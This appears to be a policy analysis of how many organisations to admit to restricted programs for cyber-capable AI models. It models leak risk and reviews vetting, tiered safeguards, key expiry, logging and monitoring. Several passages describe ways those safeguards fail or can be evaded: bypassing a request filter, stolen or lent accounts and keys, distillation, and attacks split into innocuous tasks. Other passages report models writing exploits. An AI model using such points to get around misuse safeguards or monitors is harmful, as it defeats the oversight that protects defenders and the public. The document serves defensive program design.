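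In the equal case, attackers have the model for 2.3 months on average with 50 recipients and 5.1 months with 200. The larger program provides 450 more recipient-months of exclusive use, so it remains better unless attackers do more damage in each extra month of access than about 163 recipients prevent in a month of exclusive use. If attackers do exactly that much damage, programs of 50 and 200 are equally good, and one of about 110 is better than either. In the unequal case, the best number of recipients falls from 54 to about 26 if attackers do five times as much damage in a month as the best recipient prevents.

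Nobody appears to have measured this harm. It could easily be large if attackers used the model on hospitals or power companies that had not installed fixes. But a month of exclusive use is valuable mainly for the attacks it prevents, so some of the harm is already counted in that lost benefit, and *c* should include only the damage beyond it.

Much of this harm falls on people outside the program. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models an intermediary that buys information about software flaws from researchers and shares it with paying subscribers, as the security company iDefense did. Subscribers can protect themselves, but everyone else stays exposed until a fix is available, and their losses make the business more profitable. In the model, the most profitable fee attracts only the third of users with the most to lose. The other two-thirds bear about 30%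 of the potential losses.

An unregulated intermediary that sells warnings about software flaws can earn more by leaking the flaws once its subscribers are protected. Attackers then strike everyone else, so the intermediary can charge more for a subscription. In Kannan and Telang's model, users are almost always worse off with such an intermediary than with a public body like CERT/CC, which pays nothing for reports and warns everyone. If regulation prevents leaks, the paid service does better than CERT/CC's approach only when few people would report flaws for free. The best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded body that pays researchers and shares its warnings with all users.

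Kannan and Telang's model is a useful warning that a leak rate can depend on what the leaker would gain. A recipient that sells security products might win customers if attackers obtained the AI model, although no evidence suggests that any recipient has leaked for this reason. Kannan and Telang's model can't show how the risk grows with the number of recipients, because they assume that only the intermediary leaks and never the subscribers. Their model also concerns a single flaw, while a leaked AI model can find many.

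### Unknown rates, shared suppliers and weak members

The leak rate is the most important number in the worked example, and Microsoft's record allows such different values that it could support either a short list or a long one. The lowest rate it supports is about 0.00006 per member per month. At that rate, 200 recipients do better than 50 even in the unequal case, by 46.0 to 36.6. Counting both suspected leaks along with the confirmed one, and adjusting for continuous access, raises the rate to about 0.0028. Then 50 recipients do better, by 21.5 to 10.1.

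Adding the rates also assumes that leaks are independent, which Commey acknowledges "rules out common shocks". Recipients often share suppliers, and a break-in at one company that manages logins could expose many accounts. Suppose each of 200 recipients has a 1% chance of a leak, but all of that risk comes from one login provider they share. The chance of at least one leak is then 1%, compared with 87% if the leaks were independent. But one break-in would expose all 200 accounts, and the developer might have to suspend the whole program to shut the intruder out. A candidate that relies on suppliers the program already depends on adds less to the chance of a leak than one that brings new suppliers, but it makes a leak at those shared suppliers more serious.

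Recipients differ in security as well as usefulness. Suppose that 49 recipients each have a leak rate of 0.0005 and one has a rate of 0.0255. The total is the same as for 50 standard recipients, but about half of the recipients' risk comes from one organisation. Removing it would lengthen the expected window from 6.7 to 7.4 months. To justify its place, it would have to achieve more than five times as much as the average other recipient. Attackers looking for the easiest way in would concentrate on that organisation, which would increase its share of the risk further.

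### Leaks that do not close the window

The worked example treats every leak as final, as Grimes does, but in practice many leaks do limited harm. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The project still produced its weapons, but Soviet spies obtained some of its most valuable secrets. The harm depended much less on the number of leaks than on who received the information and what it contained.

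Λ should include only leaks that close the window, and some may not. The forum group's use of Mythos Preview, for example, appears to have left the defenders' head start intact. In the unequal case with a nine-month natural close, 200 recipients do better than 50 if fewer than about 44% of leaks close the window. If only one in five does, the best number of recipients is about 200, up from 54 when every leak does.

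A stolen account may also close the window only temporarily. If each leak gave attackers access to the model for three weeks before the developer shut them out, a program with 200 recipients would lose about 1.4 of its nine months on average, instead of the 5.1 it would lose if every leak were permanent. The 1.4 figure is somewhat too low, because attackers would keep any exploits they had already made. A developer can therefore make room for more recipients by preventing leaks or by making them easier to reverse, though only prevention works against theft of the weights.

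### Fixes that outlast the window

A fix keeps protecting people after the window has closed, so when recipients do their work matters as well as how many months they have. Hagen makes a similar point in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, that a secret needs to last only long enough to serve its purpose. If recipients do most of their useful work in the first few weeks, a leak in month five takes away little of the benefit.

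Mozilla's repeated searches of Firefox suggest that finding flaws gets slower over time. If each recipient's output halved every month, 200 recipients would do better than 50 in the unequal case, by 6.4 to 5.9. Wider access does better here because the newcomers find their easiest flaws while the original recipients are already running short of easy ones.

Slow installation has a different effect. A patch that operators install only after attackers have the model may come too late. Commey treats a head start as successful only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the planned public release. With a deployment rate μ, an attacker rate λ<sub>*S*</sub> and a window of length τ, the chance of success is

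[μ / (μ + λ<sub>*S*</sub>)] × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>*S*</sub>)τ</sup>)

If defenders deploy slowly, even a long window can be nearly useless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy their protection, and attackers take three months to find a substitute. A one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would barely improve the odds.

Commey's formula leaves out leaks by the chosen recipients, but replacing λ<sub>*S*</sub> with the total leak rate Λ includes them. At Commey's illustrative deployment rate, recipients take an average of 4.8 months to deploy. With a nine-month natural close, a typical recipient has a 69% chance of finishing in time if there are 50 recipients, and a 48% chance if there are 200. In the unequal case, the smaller program is still better, but by about 10% instead of about 30%. Faster deployment would narrow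 the gap further, since more recipients would finish before a leak.

Another formal model, from *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026), estimates how long the head start should be. In it, a developer chooses how long defenders have a new AI model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has more to do, because it has to test and ship a patch and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit.

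When attackers and the defender receive each new model at the same time, better models lead to more attacks without helping the defender much. Giving the defender a head start reduces attacks. For Mythos Preview, the best modeled head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

The exact length of the best head start is much less reliable than the finding that a head start helps. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how quickly AI helps each side, so they asked a language model to play a panel of five security experts and estimate the rates. They also had to choose a penalty for delaying the public release. If the race concerns one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Their model of the race has a single defender and no leaks, so it can't show how many recipients to admit.

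It does give a target to test the leak rates against. In the worked example, the window would have a 68% chance of staying open for the full 168 days with 50 recipients, but only a 30% chance with 200. A developer with 200 recipients should therefore not count on having 168 days, and should put the fixes that protect the most people first.

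## Can program design add recipients without adding as much risk?

A developer can add recipients with less added risk by lowering each one's leak rate or by limiting what a leak exposes. In the worked example, if 200 recipients each had half the leak rate, they would add only as much risk as 100 recipients at the original rate, and the expected window would be 5.5 months instead of 3.9. Anthropic and OpenAI have both redesigned their programs since the spring to reduce the risk per recipient. Their measures should help most against borrowed and stolen accounts and much less against theft of flaws that recipients have already found.

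### Checks before admission

Identity checks are meant to stop outsiders who apply under false pretences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show government-issued photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. Applicants who want to carry out simulated attacks need more evidence. For example, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must employ two certified testers, supply a recent client reference or similar document, and have been registered for at least a year, which rules out a newly created shell company.

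These checks reveal little about what a genuine applicant will do once admitted. Hangzhou DPTech, which Microsoft expelled for breaking its confidentiality agreement, was a real security company and would probably have passed them. Anthropic therefore also considers whether an applicant might divert the capability to someone else, and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

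The applicant's security matters too, because a trustworthy organisation can still have its passwords stolen. Each of the roughly 150 organisations invited to Glasswing in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, a small device that will only complete a login on the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to meet this requirement or lose access.

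Anthropic takes the applicant's word for many of these controls. An organisation "attests" that it runs background checks or controls its staff's devices, but a careless one may do these things badly. Requirements built into the service are more dependable. For example, Anthropic's developer console will not activate privileged access for a workspace whose keys last too long.

These checks take defenders time and paperwork. Anthropic aims to decide on basic access within two days and on access for simulated attacks within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the second kind of review. Two weeks is a small part of a nine-month window. Exclusion is a bigger problem than delay, because organisations with poor security are the most likely to fail the checks and often need the most help.

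### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has two layers of cyber safeguards. A filter outside the model screens requests, and the model is trained to refuse some of the requests that get through. Verified defenders get a looser filter, but the model still refuses some of their requests. For work that the model would refuse, OpenAI trains separate permissive versions and gives them to fewer people.

GPT-5.4-Cyber refused less and could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which is useful for examining malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

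Two sample requests show how the access levels differ. The first was for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. The version for verified defenders declined and offered to check the user's own systems instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and tested it on a local copy. Such a request doesn't prove that the user has permission to attack the site, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting users beforehand and monitoring their accounts.

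In August OpenAI reorganised the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. In the Red tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

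An impostor in Blue would therefore get almost no help with the most dangerous requests, although it would get more with ordinary vulnerability work. An impostor in Red would get help with nearly everything. If these figures hold outside OpenAI's own test, the company could admit many organisations to Blue for the same risk as admitting one to Red. The test doesn't show how well the tiers limit misuse when a user disguises an attack as a series of innocent tasks.

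The terms for GPT-6 Astra are stricter. When OpenAI launched it in September, advanced cyber work was open only to a group of testers, whom the company declined to name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. By 30 November that had happened only in part, as OpenAI's table of safeguards shows:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
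| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

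Most Blue members must choose between the strongest model and fewer refusals. This is a real drawback, since Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates from frontier models. It affects independent researchers more than companies, because individuals can't apply for Red.

### Fable, Mythos and the Cyber Verification Program

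Fable and Mythos share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests to Fable. When they detect an attempt at penetration testing or exploit generation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In early tests, Fable 5.2 triggered about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims the protection is as robust as before, according to Help Net Security.

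The split lets Anthropic give the public most of the model's abilities while a filter blocks access to its hacking skills. Those skills are still in the public model, so anyone who found a reliable way past the filter would have much of what a Mythos recipient has, without stealing an account. Adding recipients doesn't make such a bypass more likely, and vetting them more carefully doesn't prevent one.

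The Cyber Verification Program originally let approved security teams use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing. The merged program has three new tiers, all with access to Mythos, and its safeguards vary by tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
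| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security requirements | Multi-factor login, keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing connections, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

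Anthropic tested these safeguards by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards would have blocked users without program access at the first prompt in all 50 trials. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 trials at some point and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked nothing and the model completed 34.

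Those 34 completions are a success rate of 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. For operations like these, a stolen Red Team account is as useful as an unrestricted one, so the protection has to come from vetting and account security. Defense Access is a much safer way to add people, but its success rate is still 8%, and an attacker with a stolen account can keep trying until someone closes the account.

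Limiting access to Mythos alone would achieve little, because Anthropic's other models are nearly as good at some of the work. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%. The tiers therefore also have to control who can use Opus without its safeguards.

The new tiers do less to reduce the risk from Glasswing's existing members. These members move into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, and need no new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and many of the organisations it added in June are power, water, telecom and healthcare providers. Some of them probably have more freedom than their work requires. Moving them to Defense Access would reduce the harm from a stolen account, with little disruption to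 their work.

### Limits on people, keys and volume

All of these tiers use hosted access, which keeps the weights away from recipients. But a defender then has to send its code to someone else's machines and can't use the model on a network with no outside connection. Hosted access also doesn't protect the model's answers once a recipient has saved them.

A cap on users leaves fewer logins to lend or steal. With 25 users each, Glasswing's first 50 or so organisations could have given the model to about 1,250 people, fewer than the thousands that the security executive David Lindner estimated. But a company that brought in extra staff during an attack could lock itself out by accident. In Anthropic's console, every administrator counts as a user, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under.

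Defense Access has no default cap. On Anthropic's Team plans, it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. Larger customers can restrict it to chosen roles or workspaces, and OpenAI's customers can restrict access to chosen projects. These restrictions keep the permissive settings away from the rest of the company if an administrator sets up the groups properly.

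Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key works. The criminals who used a stolen Claude key for roughly three weeks would have had at most seven days if it had expired weekly, unless they could also steal its replacement. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow stored keys. Anthropic recommends a system in which a customer's software proves its identity through its cloud provider and receives temporary credentials. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from internet addresses that the organisation has listed. This stops a thief elsewhere from using a stolen key, but not an intruder already inside the recipient's network.

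Volume limits would do the most to slow distillation, which takes hundreds of thousands of exchanges or more. Anthropic restricts how much of a subscriber's weekly allowance can go to Mythos and Fable, but neither company appears to have published a volume cap meant to prevent leaks. Such a cap would be hard to set because defenders searching a large body of code also send many similar requests, so a limit tight enough to stop a distiller could also stop the search.

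### Findings without a conversation

Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, lets organisations benefit from the model without giving them the model itself. Claude Enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can scan their code with Mythos 5.2, monitor the code as it changes and track whether anyone has fixed the findings. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, customers connect the code repositories they want assessed, and usage counts against their organisation's existing allowance.

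This removes several of the most dangerous uses. Someone who steals a login can't point the scanner at a company's live network or ask it to turn a finding into an exploit. The reports would also be less useful for distillation than a record of the model working through a problem, because they contain the conclusions but few of the steps.

The findings are still sensitive, since an attacker can work back from a suggested fix to an exploit. A model weaker than Mythos might be able to do this for some flaws, so someone who steals the findings may not need access to Mythos.

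A dishonest customer could also copy open-source code into its own repository and scan it. Unless Anthropic checks who is responsible for the code, the customer would learn of flaws in software that many others use. Part of this risk already exists because Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The scanner's added risk comes from the flaws that Mythos finds and the public models miss.

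Anthropic makes similar distinctions when recipients want to serve their own customers. In a managed service, a security company's staff use the model and give the customer a finished report or repaired code. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. By early December, it had opened applications for constrained products that use Defense Access with data retention, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

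A security company that serves many customers in these ways stores findings about all of them. A break-in there could expose more unpatched systems than a break-in at any single customer, so the company needs better protection than a recipient that only scans its own code.

### Logs and confidentiality

A developer has to see what an account is doing to notice misuse. Logs of requests and answers let the developer look for signs of an attack or a distillation campaign, and work out afterwards what a thief obtained. Anthropic generally keeps this data for 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, and requires retention in the Cyber Verification Program.

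Recipients have good reason to object, because their requests contain unpublished code, details of their networks and flaws they have not yet fixed. Many large customers have zero data retention arrangements, under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. In April OpenAI warned that its permissive versions might come with limits on these arrangements, especially on third-party platforms, where it may know less about who the user is and what they are trying to do.

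The logs could also be stolen, and a central store would hold every recipient's confidential work, including new lists of flaws. The start-up Cathedral did not reach users' conversations when it broke into Anthropic's internal network in October, but a later intruder might. Deleting records after 30 days limits how much an intruder could take.

It also limits what an investigator can learn. A month of logs would have covered the three weeks in which criminals used the stolen Claude key, but only the end of an intrusion like the one at Mozilla, where someone read confidential bug reports for at least a year.

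Under its earlier rules for the program, Anthropic told customers with zero retention to set up a separate workspace with retention on. Since October, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to use the whole program without retention for their internal work. The program normally requires human review of automated safety warnings. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that offer Claude, doesn't support this review, so Anthropic admits only exempt organisations there, even though their activity is the hardest to review afterwards.

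A longer-term arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is in private testing with companies including Salesforce and Stripe. The customer stores its requests and answers in cloud infrastructure that it controls, and automated monitoring checks them there for misuse. This avoids putting every customer's secrets in one place, but an intruder who took over a customer's cloud account might be able to read or delete the evidence. OpenAI similarly requires zero-retention customers to set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

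Automated monitoring also has to detect misuse, wherever the logs are kept. A monitor that checks only for hacking would probably have missed the simple websites that outsiders built with Mythos Preview in April.

### Cutting off access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a recipient's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The sooner it acts, the less attackers can produce with stolen access. In the earlier calculation, a program of 200 recipients lost about 1.4 of its nine months if every leak gave attackers three weeks of access. If the developer could shut them out within a week each time, the loss would fall to about half a month.

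Suspending accounts quickly can harm defenders. An investigator dealing with a real attack may send many of the same requests as a thief, and a mistaken suspension could take the model away when it is most needed. Moving a suspect account to a lower tier during a review would be less disruptive. The recipient could, for example, keep using the model to analyse malware but not to build exploits.

Neither company appears to have published how long it takes to notice a compromised account or to close one. The time to notice matters more than how quickly an administrator can cut off access, because a thief with valid credentials can keep using the account until someone becomes suspicious.

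### Do these measures prevent leaks?

The published tests measure how often safeguards block dangerous requests, so they are good evidence that a thief would get less from a lower-tier account. They don't measure how often accounts or findings leak. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Such tests don't cover the recipient's staff, suppliers or laptops, where many leaks would begin.

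A few measures clearly have some effect, even without experimental evidence, because an expired key doesn't work and a recipient that never receives the weights can't lose them. The case for background checks, user caps and attested security controls rests on general security practice. Microsoft's history is little reassurance, since it tightened its controls after the 2012 leak and still had to investigate suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025.

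Waiting to see whether leaks become rarer would take too long. At the leak rate in the worked example, 200 recipients would have about 2.4 leaks a year, and halving the rate would cut that to 1.2. Even if the new measures achieved nothing, there would be a 31% chance of seeing one leak or none in a year. The developers could learn more from failures that stop short of a leak, such as attempts to use expired keys or logins from unfamiliar places. They could also hire testers to apply under invented company names and count how many get in.

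## Should access start narrow and widen, or open broadly at once?

A developer can admit more recipients if its program is designed more safely, but it still has to decide how many to admit on the first day and how quickly to add the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic started with about 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. By the end of the year the two programs had grown more alike, and their results do not show which starting point was better.

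### The case for starting narrow

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it expected capabilities like Mythos Preview's to spread soon and warned that defending the world's software might take years. It therefore started with organisations whose systems make up much of what attackers could target. If a few dozen companies can fix most of the code that everyone shares, giving anyone else early access adds less protection but still increases the risk of a leak.

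A narrow start is also easier to correct than a broad one. A developer that starts with 50 recipients can add 150 more the next month, but if it starts with thousands and one of them passes an exploit to criminals, it cannot take the exploit back. Caution is most useful just after training, when the developer knows least about what the model can do and how people might misuse it.

The delay also gives the developer time to work on safeguards. In April, Anthropic planned to test and refine new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. A developer that released its strongest model to everyone at once would discover the gaps in its safeguards when attackers exploited them.

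### The case for opening broadly

OpenAI argued that a short access list leaves too many defenders waiting. Its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, points out that criminals can already do real damage with mid-range models, and that many of their targets run old software or install patches late. That same month, OpenAI wrote that people were getting stronger results from existing models by giving them better supporting software and more computing time. If the danger grows gradually in this way, developers have no clear point at which to start restricting access, and defenders waiting for an invitation are already falling behind.

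OpenAI also objected to developers choosing who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", Axios reported. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that help should not go only to "the Fortune 50". OpenAI's alternative was to publish criteria that any defender could try to meet, and to automate the checks over time. This has a practical advantage if developers are bad at predicting which defenders will be useful. In the worked example, 50 recipients picked at random achieved less than half as much as all 200 candidates.

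OpenAI, however, initially kept the permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the policy as broad access that grows with trust and safeguards. The two companies therefore agreed that the most dangerous capabilities should go to a few recipients first, and differed mainly over whether other defenders could apply.

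Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access lets them earn money from powerful models while restricting the models' hacking skills. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which suggests limiting access can also be good publicity.

### How soon would attackers have caught up?

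Mid-2026 estimates of how long attackers would need range from three months to a year, partly because they measure different things.

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. It did not explain how it arrived at that figure. The next day Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that China was three to six months behind the United States. His estimate was about Chinese developers, and criminals might or might not have access to their best models.

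The UK AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models and compared them with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network attacks. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so open models appeared to be catching up faster.

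AISI warned that these lags do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that an AISI official had given a similar range of five to seven months in June.

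| Estimate | What it describes | Implied date for matching Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 6 to 12 months from June | When many other developers will have such models | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Castro: 3 to 6 months | How far China trails the United States | July to October 2026, counted from the April launch |
| AISI: 4 to 7 months | How far two open models trailed closed ones on cyber tests | August to November 2026, counted from the April launch |

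OpenAI caught up well before any of these dates. It released GPT-5.5 in April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI kept safeguards on the standard version, so the release did not simply give attackers the capability. But the defenders' head start then depended on both companies. Even if Anthropic admitted few recipients, an attacker could try to get a similar capability by gaining access through OpenAI's program or bypassing its safeguards.

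Chinese developers took longer. Moonshot was still well behind in July, three and a half months after Glasswing's launch, when the British institute and its American counterpart tested its Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

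In October Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. On Moonshot's own cyber test, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without such precautions scored 90.5%. Outsiders had not verified either result, and a private test cannot show how close the model is to Mythos Preview. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. It could meet that aim and still release a model that matches Mythos Preview, because closed models have improved since April.

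As of early December, no public test appears to have shown an open model matching Mythos Preview. The dates implied by the Castro and AISI lags have passed, while Anthropic's estimated range has only just begun, so Anthropic's slower estimate for open models looks more accurate so far. In Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), published on 30 November, Brad Medairy of the consultancy Booz Allen still describes finding vulnerabilities as a clear American advantage. He is not neutral, because his firm was in Glasswing and sells cybersecurity to the US government.

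The natural time to end a narrow program may also differ by attacker. A hostile state could use a Chinese developer's best model months before the public sees it, while a criminal group without such connections has to wait for open weights. A narrow program might therefore still delay criminals after it has stopped delaying a state.

### How Anthropic widened access

Anthropic always described Glasswing as a starting point, and it began widening access after eight weeks.

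| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with most cyber work blocked |
| 21 August | Business customers of Claude Security | Scans of their own code by Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals who pass verification | Mythos 5.1, with safeguards that vary by tier |
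| November | The same verified users; Claude Security customers | Mythos 5.2, directly or through scans |
| 30 November | Verified US public-sector teams | Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for government work |

Besides infrastructure operators, the June group included Samsung, the login company Okta, NATO and the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026).

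When Anthropic gave this group access, it said that no developer it knew of had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, after what the company called extensive testing to ensure that users could not get around the restrictions. Anthropic chose caution over precision in designing the safeguards, and acknowledged that they would also divert some legitimate security work. Defenders who needed the model's hacking skills still had to wait.

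SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that in August Anthropic widened access to the model's results first, because it considered direct, unrestricted access the riskiest arrangement. Direct access followed in October with the merged program described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic says independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can now apply for the program's lowest tier. Glasswing had excluded most of them in April.

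Even this falls far short of what Anthropic thinks defenders will need. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. At the leak rate in the worked example, 200,000 recipients with direct access would leak 200 times a month, with the first leak coming in under four hours on average. Nobody could keep a capability exclusive on that scale, so access can grow that far only if most defenders receive results instead of the model, if safeguards stop misuse by people who get in, or if attackers already have something as good.

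### What widening in stages gains and costs

A leak does less harm the closer it comes to the window's natural close, and the worked example can show how strongly this favours waiting to add recipients. Suppose again that the window would close after nine months without a leak, and that another 150 recipients either join the first 50 at the start, join later or never join. The table gives the expected work recipients finish before the window closes, measured in months of the best recipient's work (middle column) and in recipient-months (last column).

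| Schedule | If a few recipients are far more useful | If all are equally useful |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 30.0 | 334 |
| 50, then 200 after six months | 30.5 | 534 |
| 50, then 200 after two months | 26.6 | 714 |
| 200 from the start | 23.0 | 784 |

If a few recipients provide most of the benefit, waiting six months to widen access is best, though it barely beats never widening. If all recipients are equally useful, every month of waiting makes the result worse. A developer that cannot tell which case it faces might do best to widen after about two months, as Anthropic did. That schedule comes within 13% of the best one in both columns of the table, and no other schedule listed does as well in its worse case. These figures depend on guessed leak rates, but they show that staging can be sensible under uncertainty even when it is not the best choice in either case.

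The table leaves out the time that recipients need to put their protection in place. If this takes 4.8 months on average, as in the earlier example, a recipient admitted at the start along with 199 others has a 48% chance of finishing before the window closes. The chance drops to 40% if it is admitted after two months and 23% after six. An operator that needs a year on average has a 26% chance if admitted at the start and an 11% chance after six months. Late admission therefore hurts slow organisations most, proportionally, and these are often the small utilities and hospitals that a developer is inclined to leave until last.

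A late recipient can at least search its systems quickly. One analyst at Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, a job that the firm says would normally take a larger team several months. Installing the fixes takes longer. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular warned in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) that security advisories would arrive faster than companies could handle them in their "change windows", the scheduled times when they alter live systems.

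Waiting for access has some benefits. By the time an operator such as a hospital gets access, its suppliers may have fixed many of the flaws it would otherwise have found, and the model will probably be better. Anthropic also offered trusted security teams the search tools it had built for Glasswing's partners, so newcomers don't have to build their own. An operator can also prepare for patches without any model, by listing its equipment and arranging maintenance in advance. But it gets these benefits only if someone tells it to prepare and its suppliers use their own early access well.

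### Who should go first?

The order of access should depend on how long each candidate needs to fix flaws, as well as on usefulness and security. Suppose a water company stops its pumps for maintenance every March and September. If it finds a flaw in July, it can install the fix in September, but if it finds one in October, it may have to wait until March. If attackers are likely to catch up in December, the company should get access by summer, or get help with temporary protection instead. A company that can repair its own website in a day loses much less by waiting.

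Makers of widely used software should usually get access first, since their patches have to reach the most systems. Both companies roughly followed this order. Anthropic began with large software makers and security vendors, then added more infrastructure operators in June. OpenAI's action plan gave priority to organisations that protect thousands or millions of others, and started with the finance industry. It proposed reaching smaller hospitals, schools and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries.

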